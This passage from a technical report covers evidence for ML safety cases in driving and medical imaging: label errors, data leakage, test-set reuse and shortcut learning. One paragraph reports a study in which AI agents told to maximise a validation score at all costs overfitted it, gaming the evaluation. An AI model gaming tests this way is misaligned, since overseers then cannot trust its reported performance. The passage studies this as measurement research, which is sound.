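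Staging gives developers control over what happens, but Koopman warns that closed courses and simulators test only "things you have thought of". Staged data can also be less varied than their volume suggests, as when a hundred clips all show the same actor in the same wheelchair.

Augmenting real images, for example by adding rain or pasting in objects, is cheaper, as is creating images with a generative model. Koopman expects generative AI to help with some rare combinations but not to be sufficient, because it too depends on statistical patterns. A model trained on few examples of something may not reliably produce realistic new ones.

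Liu and colleagues simulated traffic with more frequent dangerous encounters than real traffic has, then corrected for this when they calculated the crash rate, a technique called importance sampling. The correction avoids biasing the estimate, provided that the simulated road users behave like real ones. The tests showed that the self-driving software Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, and its developers fixed the problem.

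That is a gain in finding failures. Developers can separately measure whether extra rare examples make a network safer by training it with and without them. They should compare the two versions on real rare cases that neither has seen, and check that performance on common cases has not dropped.

### Yellow clothing, a bending bus and school buses

Some gaps in the data are simple. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. This failure is dangerous because people wear such clothing to be seen, often while standing next to traffic.

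In March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles. According to the company, the car had recognised that the bus had two sections, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section and braked too late. As in the Tempe crash, the developers needed sequences rather than just more still images, in this case showing a bus turning or pulling out while one section hides the other.

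Training on relevant examples may not fix a known failure. Koopman cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. The correct behaviour depends on context, because a stop sign on the side of a bus applies only when it is extended. Koopman speculates that the difficulty comes from end-to-end learning, in which developers train the system as a whole to turn sensor data into driving, making it hard to work out what new data would correct a recurring error. A safety case that lists a rare case as fixed therefore needs test results on new examples of it, as well as a record that the developers added it to the training set.

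## Accuracy of labels and its effect on what can be measured

Developers check whether a network handles a case correctly by comparing its output with labels. Some of those labels are wrong, which limits how low an error rate a test can detect.

### Kinds of label error

Five kinds of error are common in driving data.

| Label error | Effect in training | Effect in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The network learns to treat such objects as background | A correct detection counts as a false alarm, and a miss goes uncounted |
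| Wrong class | The network learns to confuse the two classes | A correct answer counts as wrong, and the matching wrong answer as right |
| Loose or shifted box | The network learns imprecise positions | An accurate box may fail the overlap test |
| Box out of step with the sensor data | The network learns to place moving objects ahead of or behind their true position | Position errors look larger or smaller than they are |
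| Inconsistent rule for partly hidden objects | The network gets contradictory examples | The score depends on who labelled the image |

Any of these errors can be random or systematic. A random error is a slip that could as easily have happened on another image, such as a click on the wrong class. A systematic error recurs in the same circumstances, for example when a labelling team always leaves out people behind fences. A network can often learn the right pattern despite a few random slips, because correct examples outnumber them. But it will learn a systematic error as if it were part of the task. If the same team labelled the test data, the network loses no marks for ignoring people behind fences. (If the errors go with some feature of the background, it may also learn a spurious correlation.)

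Written rules prevent some systematic errors. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system must locate pedestrians within 50 centimetres, and their sample data requirement is that labellers record the part of the pedestrian closest to the roadway. Without such a rule, two careful labellers could mark positions a body's width apart, which might use up the whole tolerance.

### The measurement floor

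Suppose a network decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. It is wrong with probability e, and the label is independently wrong with probability η. The test counts a failure whenever the two disagree, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong:

measured disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η

If the network is wrong once in 10,000 images (e = 0.0001) and 1% of labels are wrong (η = 0.01), the network's measured disagreement with the labels is 0.000099 + 0.009999, or about 1.01%. A perfect network's would be 1.00%, which is so close that the test cannot reveal the network's own error rate.

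Developers could try to subtract the label errors by rearranging the formula, but they would need to know η almost exactly. If they thought it was 0.9%, they would calculate a model error rate of 0.11%, eleven times the true figure. If they thought it was 1.1%, they would calculate a negative rate.

A better remedy is to re-examine every disagreement between the network and the labels. A million test images would produce about 10,098 disagreements, 9,999 from label errors and 99 from network errors. Reviewers who judged all of them correctly would find 99 of the network's 100 errors by looking at about 1% of the images. They would miss the remaining error because the label on that image is wrong too and agrees with the network's output. This remedy depends heavily on label errors and network errors being independent. If people and networks tend to fail on the same images, far more of the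 network's errors will stay hidden.

### What audits have found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, showed that such errors are common in widely used test data. They used an algorithm to flag labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted, then showed each flagged item to five people, using only a sample of the flagged items in the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Across ten datasets of images, text and audio, the average error rate was at least 3.3%. In ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, they found 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images, or 5.8%. A majority of reviewers preferred the algorithm's alternative label in only about half of these. Many of the rest showed several objects or divided the reviewers.

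These rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that the same technique leaves many mislabelled medical images undetected.

Northcutt and colleagues also compared larger and smaller networks on the mislabelled images. The larger networks' predictions matched the original wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had learned the labellers' systematic errors, which an uncorrected test counts as correct answers.

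Test sets made of difficult images are likely to contain more label errors. In the example above, 99% of the network's apparent failures were label errors, so a "hard" test set built from those failures would have had mostly bad labels. ImageNet-Hard consists largely of images that earlier models got wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared the labels of 5,464 of its images with a fresh annotation and found that 32% of the images had no correct label. Developers who build verification data from difficult cases, or from errors flagged by a deployed fleet, should therefore check those labels more carefully than the rest.

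The newest large audit of driving data is *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), which re-annotated KITTI, Cityscapes (another collection of street scenes) and two sets of everyday photographs. Annotators marked every object they could see, in three rounds, and others drew the boxes. At least eleven people then chose a class for each object. The table gives the errors this revealed as a percentage of the original labels. "Large and clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have a class probability of at least 80%, based on the annotators' answers.

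| | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, large and clear objects | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, large and clear objects | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The first row overstates how careless KITTI's labellers were, because the audit counted every visible object in regions that KITTI marks as "don't care" and leaves unlabelled. KITTI documents this choice, but a developer who uses the dataset must still explain why the objects in those regions do not matter for safety. The figures for large objects are too low, because errors on large objects are divided by the number of labels for objects of all sizes.

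The new labels also changed the test scores. The average precision of RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5% to 27.3%, while that of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. Penquitt and colleagues describe model rankings as largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO overtook RT-DETR, probably because RT-DETR had learned which objects KITTI's labellers leave out.

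In an earlier audit, reported in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked only pedestrians in a fifth of KITTI's labelled images, and excluded "don't care" regions, very small figures and doubtful cases. They still found 97 overlooked pedestrians and 109 badly placed boxes, compared with 896 original labels. They put the rate of missing or inaccurate labels at 18% or more.

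Timing errors are harder to see because the box may fit the sensor data perfectly. A rotating laser scanner takes about 100 milliseconds to sweep the scene, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. If the labeller fits the box to points recorded 30 milliseconds after the frame's official time, the box is 0.9 metres too far forward. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated the true positions by fitting a smooth path to each vehicle's points. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, it found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, with larger errors for faster vehicles. The Argoverse 2 sequences were the fastest in that dataset, so typical errors there are probably smaller.

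In Argoverse 2 the boxes tended to be too far forward, which makes the gap to a car ahead look longer. In the other two datasets they tended to be too far back, which makes the gap to an oncoming car look longer. To estimate the effect on test scores, Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors of a similar size to Argoverse 2's validation labels. A detector's average precision fell from 30.5% to 26.0%, a larger drop than its lead over the previous best system. But random errors are easier to notice than a consistent shift, because a network trained and tested on boxes with the same forward shift could score well while misjudging every gap.

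### Diagnoses without a single right answer

Medical labels often come from reports or expert opinion, and both can be wrong. Software that extracts labels from chest X-ray reports can misread phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia" or "cannot exclude effusion", according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, and estimates that at least 27.3% of the 1,047 test answers are probably wrong.

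Some of these errors can be corrected from the original records. The labels in ODIR-5K, a set of eye photographs, do not reliably show which of a patient's eyes is diseased. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) recovers separate labels from the clinicians' notes on each eye.

Label errors distort results most when a disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, and the labels are right for all of them but wrong for 5% of the healthy patients. Then 595 patients are labeled ill, 495 of them wrongly. A perfect model would identify only the 100 who are really ill, so its measured sensitivity would be 17%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) also found in simulations that the distortion depends on how common the disease is, and it recommends prioritizing the avoidance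 of false positive labels when findings are rare.

Experts sometimes disagree because the image is ambiguous. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* cites day-to-day error rates of 3–5% for radiologists, and disagreement of nearly 25% on certain tasks. The way experts resolve disagreements also affects a model's measured error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by adjudication, which means discussing a case until they reach a decision. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the adjudicated labels than against the majority-vote labels.

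When experts disagree about a medical image, a later biopsy or the course of the disease can settle some cases. For the others, developers can keep the experts' split, such as eight votes to three, as a "soft" label and report results on disputed cases separately. They can do the same for images of a distant shape in the dark that might be a pedestrian. Dropping disputed images removes uncertain labels but also makes the test easier, because people often disagree about the images that are hardest to interpret.

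### Arguing that the labels are accurate

A safety case usually begins by describing how people made the labels, including their training and the written rules they followed. Developers can collect several labels per item and take a majority vote. If three people each make independent errors on 1% of images, the vote is wrong on 0.03%. But if half of each person's errors come from images that mislead everyone, the vote is wrong on at least 0.5%. When experts checked a sample of KITTI labels, they found the wrong class on 3.4% of the original labels and 3.5% of the labels based on eleven or more votes, so voting brought no measurable improvement.

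Agreement statistics measure how consistent labellers are. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If two labellers each mark 5% of images as containing a pedestrian, they would agree on 90.5% of images by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two labellers agree on 95% of images, kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the labels can be wrong even when kappa is 1, since both labellers may follow the same bad rule.

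The most direct evidence of label accuracy is an audit of a random sample. If experts check 3,000 labels and find no errors, the audit supports an error rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for the 299 low-sun encounters: if the error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

This result has several limits:

- The bound of 0.1% is still ten times the model error rate in the earlier example. Getting the bound down to 0.01% would take about 30,000 labels without an error.
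- The experts may overlook errors. If they catch only half, the audit supports a bound of 0.2%.
- A sample of labels cannot reveal objects that have no label, so the experts must also search whole images.
- The bound applies to the average. If 1% of the labels are of pedestrians at night, the sample contains about 30 of them, and 30 labels without an error support a bound of only about 10%.

Automatic error detection takes less work than checking a random sample, but it cannot replace one. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods on the real errors from their 2026 audit. The best method was simple. It ranks the detections that have no matching label by the detector's confidence and flags those at the top. On KITTI it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the items it flagged were real errors. On Cityscapes the figures were 44% and 28%. Developers can use such a list to correct labels,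 but they cannot conclude from a short list that few errors remain.

Careless correction can make a dataset worse. In the quickest check in the 2025 audit of pedestrian labels, eleven people judged whether a box contained a pedestrian, and this introduced more errors than it removed. The most thorough process avoided this by splitting the question in two and collecting more answers on disputed boxes. It took about 125 seconds of annotators' time per box, compared with 38 for the quickest check.

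### Labels made by large models

Large models can label images far faster than people. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, used a general-purpose detector to label 70,000 driving images in 0.31 hours, for about 29 cents of computing. They estimate that people would have needed 2,500 hours, at seven seconds for each of nearly 1.3 million boxes. But the best machine labels for these images had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.499 against the human labels. A labeller would score about the same if half its boxes were right and it found half the objects. Some mismatches will be human errors, but labels this poor could not support a claim of a low failure rate.

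Models can also check labels made by people. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) planted errors in KITTI and asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to find them. Of the errors passed to it, GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes but only 59% of the shifted boxes. A smaller model they trained for the task caught 97% and 90%, respectively. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, AI judges found only 40% of the real label errors in ImageNet-Hard.

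A common compromise is for a model to propose labels and people to review them. Abbaspour and colleagues report that doing this with SAM2, a model that outlines objects, can reduce manual work by about a third. However, reviewers may accept the proposed labels too readily. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled the themes of conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when measured against labels from unaided people and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although the model had not changed. The suggestions also did not save time.

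That task was subjective, and people may resist a bad suggestion more readily when they are labeling something they can see, such as a car. Penquitt and colleagues compared the class labels people gave with and without a suggestion. For kitchen objects, a suggestion raised the probability that people chose the suggested class by 17 percentage points, but in KITTI they found no such bias. They did not test whether people notice objects that the model missed, which matters more for safety.

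If the labelling model and the tested network share blind spots, the measurement floor no longer applies, and the test can give a result that is far too good. If c is the probability that both are wrong about the same image, the formula becomes

measured disagreement = e + η − 2c

Suppose the network and the labels are each wrong on 1% of images, and on 0.9% of images they give the same wrong answer. They then disagree on only 0.2% of images, so the measured error rate is a fifth of the network's true error rate. Re-examining the disagreements would not uncover the shared errors, because the network and the labels agree on those images.

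*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that one model's repeated judgements of the same item are strongly correlated, so asking it several times adds little information.

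The evidence for perception is less direct. In their 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues used two detectors trained on KITTI's labels to look for pedestrian labels that were missing or badly placed. Of the 330 such errors, one detector found 186 and the other found 260, so they missed 44% and 21% of the pedestrians that people had also missed or labelled badly.

Developers can make the labeller and the tested network less likely to share errors by giving the labeller information that the network lacks, such as laser-scanner data or later frames in which a hidden pedestrian comes into view. They can measure the shared errors that remain by having people label a random sample of images without seeing the machine's suggestions. In the pedestrian audit, drawing a box this way took about 44 seconds, so 3,000 boxes would take about 37 hours. If the network misses noticeably more pedestrians when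 scored against these labels than against the machine's labels for the same images, testing against the machine's labels undercounted the network's errors.

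## Keeping test data independent of development data

Even with perfect labels, a test result estimates performance on new inputs only if the test inputs could not have influenced the model through either the training data or the developers' choices. If they could have, engineers call the problem leakage.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in new scenes but none in scenes that closely resemble a training image. If half the test images closely resemble a training image, the measured miss rate is 5%. A larger test set collected in the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around the same wrong estimate.

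### How test images reach the training data

A common mistake is to split video frames at random. If developers randomly assign 70% of frames to training, 91% of the test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.3²). At ten frames a second and 36 km/h, the car moves only a metre between neighbouring frames.

Medical scans have the same problem, because an MRI scan is a stack of slices through one patient. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Yagis and colleagues on brain scans, in which splitting the data by slice instead of by patient inflated accuracy by 40–55% on smaller datasets and 20–45% on larger ones.

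Preparing the data before splitting it can also cause leakage. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a cancer classifier must tolerate X-rays rotated by up to 15 degrees, so developers add copies of each image, rotated in one-degree steps. If they split the data after adding the copies, almost every test image has a rotated version of itself in the training set. A subtler leak occurs when developers fill in missing blood pressure readings with a formula fitted to all patients, including those in the test set.

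The last route is pretraining. Many developers start from a network that someone else trained on images from the internet, which may include the test set. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) collects the overlaps that model developers have reported, which range from under 1% for a collection of Instagram pictures to as much as 21.5% for the data behind CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text. Overlap does not always matter. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which describes another pretrained network, reports that near-duplicates barely affected its results. But developers ran most of these checks on their own models. A carmaker can largely avoid this problem by recording its test data after the pretraining data were collected.

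### Removing the overlap

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, measured the effect of duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs long used to compare networks. They used a network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. About 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had duplicates in the training set. One standard network had an error rate of 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 duplicates, against 26.1% on the whole test set. Replacing the duplicates with new images raised the error rates of six networks by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100.

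*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines six datasets that represent malicious software as images. After de-duplication, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial leakage, with no measurable drop on the other two. De-duplication also shrinks the training set, but a further experiment showed that this did not cause the drop.

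The largest effect in driving data comes from training and test samples that share locations. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that map the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around a car from its current sensor data. In the nuScenes dataset, 85.5% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, as were 41.9% in Argoverse 2. The networks could therefore score well by recognising the place and recalling its map. One correctly drew a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers.

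Lilja and colleagues re-split nuScenes and Argoverse 2 by location, keeping the sets the same size and the mix of districts similar. The share of test samples within 5 metres of a training sample fell to about 1% in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, a leading method, fell from 72.7% to 26.2% on nuScenes and from 65.3% to 55.2% on Argoverse 2.

The leak would also have misled developers about what data to collect. Training on four times as many frames from the same drives raised the score by up to 24.9 points with the original nuScenes split but by at most 0.7 points with the new one, because extra frames of the same streets teach a network little about other streets.

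nuScenes was intended mainly for detecting and tracking objects. Its original split divided the data by time so that the same parked car would not appear in the same position in both sets. This is a reasonable precaution for a vehicle detector, but it doesn't help when a network predicts maps, because the road stays the same from one day to the next. Whether two images are independent therefore depends on what the network has to predict.

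In most of these studies, removing the leak hardly changed how the models ranked, but *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that leakage through shared photographers flipped the rankings of models that predict where a picture was taken. A safety case depends on the failure rate, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

### Detecting a leak

Babu and colleagues proposed testing a split for leakage by deliberately leaking more data. They used Cirrus, a driving dataset with seven sequences from different places, with five sequences for training and two for testing. They swapped a tenth of the test images into the training set, then two tenths, and so on, retraining a detector each time. Its mean average precision was 48.6% with no leak, 59.5% after the first tenth and 83.5% when the training set contained every test image. The first tenth produced almost a third of the total gain, probably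 because a random tenth of the frames includes a near neighbour of most of the others.

From this they derived the rule that a split probably had a leak already if leaking the first or second tenth raises the score by 5% or less relative to the previous step. They applied it to KITTI's labelled images, using the first 70% of the files for training and the rest for testing. The detector scored 85.2% at the start and gained no more than 1.2% at any step.

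They also compared perceptual hashes, which are short codes that are similar for images that look similar. In KITTI, 851 pairs of training and test images had identical codes and about 27,000 pairs had similar ones, compared with 47 similar pairs in Cirrus. Files 1453 and 5442 in KITTI had identical codes, so splitting the dataset in file order does not keep similar scenes together.

The hashes are stronger evidence than the rule. A detector that already does well has little room to improve, so an easy but clean test set could also trigger the rule. The starting score on KITTI was higher than the score on Cirrus with every test image leaked. The 5% threshold also comes from a single dataset.

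In industry, people mostly notice leaks when a result looks suspicious. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiences of ten practitioners at one carmaker. All six who built models or prepared data had encountered leakage, some only in academic or personal projects. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them 70/30 at random. Another found recordings of the same road driven in opposite directions, which a check for similar images could easily miss. A third became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in scenarios with little data. Those who had encountered leaks at work said the leaks were caught in feasibility studies or pilots, long before production, but these accounts cannot include leaks that nobody noticed.

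The two system designers and two verification engineers said they had never encountered leakage in their work. They mainly considered whether test data covered enough scenarios. This is a concern because verification is the last chance to find a leak, and a test set can cover every scenario even if all its streets are also in the training set.

### Choosing among many models

A test set can lose its independence even if none of its images are used for training. When developers compare models on it and keep the best, they select for luck on those images as well as for quality.

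The cost is easy to calculate if the developers fix all the models in advance. For one model and n independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured error rate is wrong by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). For m models, the probability that at least one is wrong by that much is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is called the union bound. Setting this sum equal to a tolerated risk δ gives

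ε = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 test images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margins are:

| Models compared | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 |

The formula is also pessimistic. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and a margin of one percentage point, it allows about 550 models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculates the probabilities exactly for models with typical accuracy and gets 257,397 models. Real models also tend to make the same mistakes, which roughly quadruples the number.

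But developers rarely fix their models in advance. They look at a score before deciding what to try next, and in the worst case this makes the error grow with √(m/n) instead of √(ln m/n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, ignoring constants, that is 32 percentage points instead of 2.6. Someone could exploit this by submitting random answers, keeping the sets that score above chance and combining them by majority vote. The combined model would score higher despite having learned nothing about the task.

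Ordinary research seems to stay far from this worst case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old sets for almost a decade. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

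Each point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. This counts against tuning as the cause of the drop, because the newest models, whose developers had seen the most results, should then have gained least on the new images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily annotators had recognised the objects, and average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. But they could not rule out that reusing the old sets had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

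In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) used 36,000 trained models to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates accuracy. In each run they tried 30 random training settings and chose the best one on either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small language tasks, which in most cases was less than the normal variation between runs. A search that learns from earlier scores could inflate accuracy more than a random search does.

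These results are reassuring for researchers who compare models, but they give less support to a safety case, partly because developers have a strong incentive to pass a safety test. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models while repeatedly consulting a validation set. With neutral instructions, the agents' methods held up on new data. When the agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, their results at 38 of 102 checkpoints were more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data.

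Safety reports also break results down by condition, which gives developers more information than a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this extra information can greatly increase the test set size needed in the worst case. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. The gap between scores on the reused test data and on held-out data was typically about twice as large when the feedback covered several tasks as when it was a single score. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

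Selecting a detector by its test results has the largest effect when the test allows few failures. The low-sun test requires 299 encounters without a failure, and a detector that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing. If developers try 20 such detectors and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The chance is lower if the detectors are similar and fail in the same encounters, but the developers would have to demonstrate the similarity. The union bound holds without that evidence, and it requires 597 encounters without a failure to keep the chance that at least one of the 20 passes below 5%.

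### Splitting rules and separate teams

Developers should split the data into development and test sets in a way that matches the claim in the safety case. The test data should differ from the development data in the same ways that operational data will.

| The detector or classifier must work on | Keep entirely on one side of the split |
|---|---|
| New trips along a fixed shuttle route | Each drive |
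| New streets in the same city | Every drive through the same area |
| New patients at the same hospital | Every scan of the same patient |
| Patients at another hospital | All data from each hospital |
| Future data | Everything recorded after a chosen date |

Some data need more than one splitting rule. If developers stage encounters with actors, for example, they should keep each actor, as well as each street, on one side of the split. They should split the data before adding altered copies, and fit any formula for filling in missing values on the development data alone. Searching for similar images across the split can then reveal remaining overlap. Some of the carmaker's practitioners do this with features from networks such as CLIP, and also compare GPS positions.

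Strict splitting leaves fewer independent groups: Cirrus's 1,790 test images, for example, come from only two sequences. It also makes the sets harder to balance, and Lilja and colleagues had to draw the boundaries between regions by hand. (Their separate splits by whole city test a different claim, about performance in a new city.)

Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be independent in proportion to how critical the model is. For the most critical models, this may mean a separate team or organisation as well as separate data. The verification team must also keep a log of how it prevented the developers from seeing its data. However, the verification team needs to know which streets, dates and patients are in the development data, or it may collect the same ones by accident.

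The team can also limit what developers learn from each test. Bertran and colleagues tried telling the agents only whether a new model had beaten the previous best. The agents did at least as well as with full scores, and the restriction makes it possible to calculate a margin of error for the results. With 5,000 validation samples and at most 50 submissions, that margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. *TAME* (2026) derives a similar bound for a test set that is replaced after a fixed number of accepted models. Rejected models do not count towards that number, so they use up the test set more slowly than accepted ones.

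### When developers need to see a failure

Hawkins and colleagues advise hiding verification data from developers, which stops them from patching individual failures. But developers cannot easily fix a problem if they know only that the detector failed.

Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in six of the 299 low-sun encounters. The verification team could describe the condition, "low sun on a wet road", and let the developers collect their own examples. This keeps the footage secret and encourages a general fix, but the description may miss the real cause, such as the pedestrians' dark clothing. If the team hands over the footage, the developers can investigate properly, but those encounters become development data.

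A compromise is to give the developers three of the six failures and withhold the other three. If the new version handles the released failures but not the withheld ones, the developers have probably fixed the individual examples instead of the underlying weakness. Passing all six would still not support a claim about the failure rate, because the team chose encounters that were difficult for the old version.

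For that claim the team needs another 299 encounters from new sites and days. Even with fresh data, repeated attempts raise the risk of passing a bad detector. A detector that still fails 1% of the time has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. The team can keep the total risk below 5% by allowing 2.5% on the first attempt and halving that limit for each later attempt. The first three attempts then require 368, 437 and 505 encounters without a failure. Since each failed attempt makes the next test larger, developers have a reason to find the cause of the failure before they try again.

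One of the carmaker's practitioners recommended a fixed evaluation set, recorded in different places from the training data. Such a set is useful for comparing software versions over several years, but every decision based on it makes it less independent of development. It is better suited to being internal test data, with fresh verification data for the decision to release.

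## Spurious correlations and hidden confounders

Test data can come from new streets or patients and still contain the same misleading patterns as the development data. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but may not hold in operation. For example, if most pedestrians in a collection are on zebra crossings, a network can score well by finding zebra crossings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls this shortcut learning and argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it.

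### How a shortcut passes the test

Training strengthens any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. Suppose that half of 10,000 images contain a pedestrian, and that a crossing appears in 95% of those images and 5% of the others. Network A has learned to detect only crossings, while network B detects people but makes some mistakes.

| | Images | Network A correct | Network B correct |
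|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 4,750 | 100% | 93% |
| Pedestrian elsewhere | 250 | 0% | 93% |
| Empty crossing | 250 | 0% | 93% |
| No pedestrian and no crossing | 4,750 | 100% | 93% |
| All images | 10,000 | 95% | 93% |

A developer who compares average accuracy will choose network A, which misses every pedestrian away from a crossing. If 30% of the pedestrians the car meets are away from crossings, the network will miss that 30%. New test images from other streets would not reveal this problem if the developers collected them in the same way, because about 95% of the pedestrians would again be on crossings.

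Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, produced this failure deliberately. They trained networks on small image collections in which a false clue almost always matched the label. In one, the task was to recognise cancer in tissue slides, and the clue was a colour cast that differed between hospitals. The network scored 99% on validation data with the same correlation. When they tested it on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of class and colour, it was right only 9.2% of the time in the worst combination.

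That network had classified every training image correctly, including those where the colour pointed to the wrong class. Each class had only eight such images, so the network could memorise them without learning to recognise cancer. Simple clues were the most harmful. Networks relied almost entirely on background brightness, but less on a person's gender, which is harder to recognise.

### Confounders, context and parts of the object

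A confounder, in this setting, is a factor in data collection that affects both the image and the label. In a collection of X-rays, it might be the hospital:

style of the text on the image ← hospital → share of patients with pneumonia

Pneumonia causes cloudy patches in the lungs, so these patches are a sign of the disease in any hospital. The style of the text predicts pneumonia only while the patients come from the same mix of hospitals. Similarly, legs are part of a pedestrian, while a crossing is only a place where pedestrians are often found.

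*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Water birds tend to be near water, so a network that relies on the background will often be right but will fail on the exceptions. If one photographer took most of the pictures of water birds and signed them, the signature is a clue that may disappear completely in operation. Medical photographs can also contain traces of a doctor's opinion, such as ink drawn around suspicious moles, which will then predict skin cancer.

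Context may also help a network make fewer mistakes. For example, a blurred upright shape on a crossing is more likely to be a person than the same shape on a motorway. But relying on context is dangerous if the network cannot recognise a person when there is no crossing.

### Hospitals, text markers and chest drains

The best-documented cases come from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent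 to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from both institutions together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled score can exceed both because, in about 73% of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Another network identified the hospital in more than 99.9% of these images, and ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

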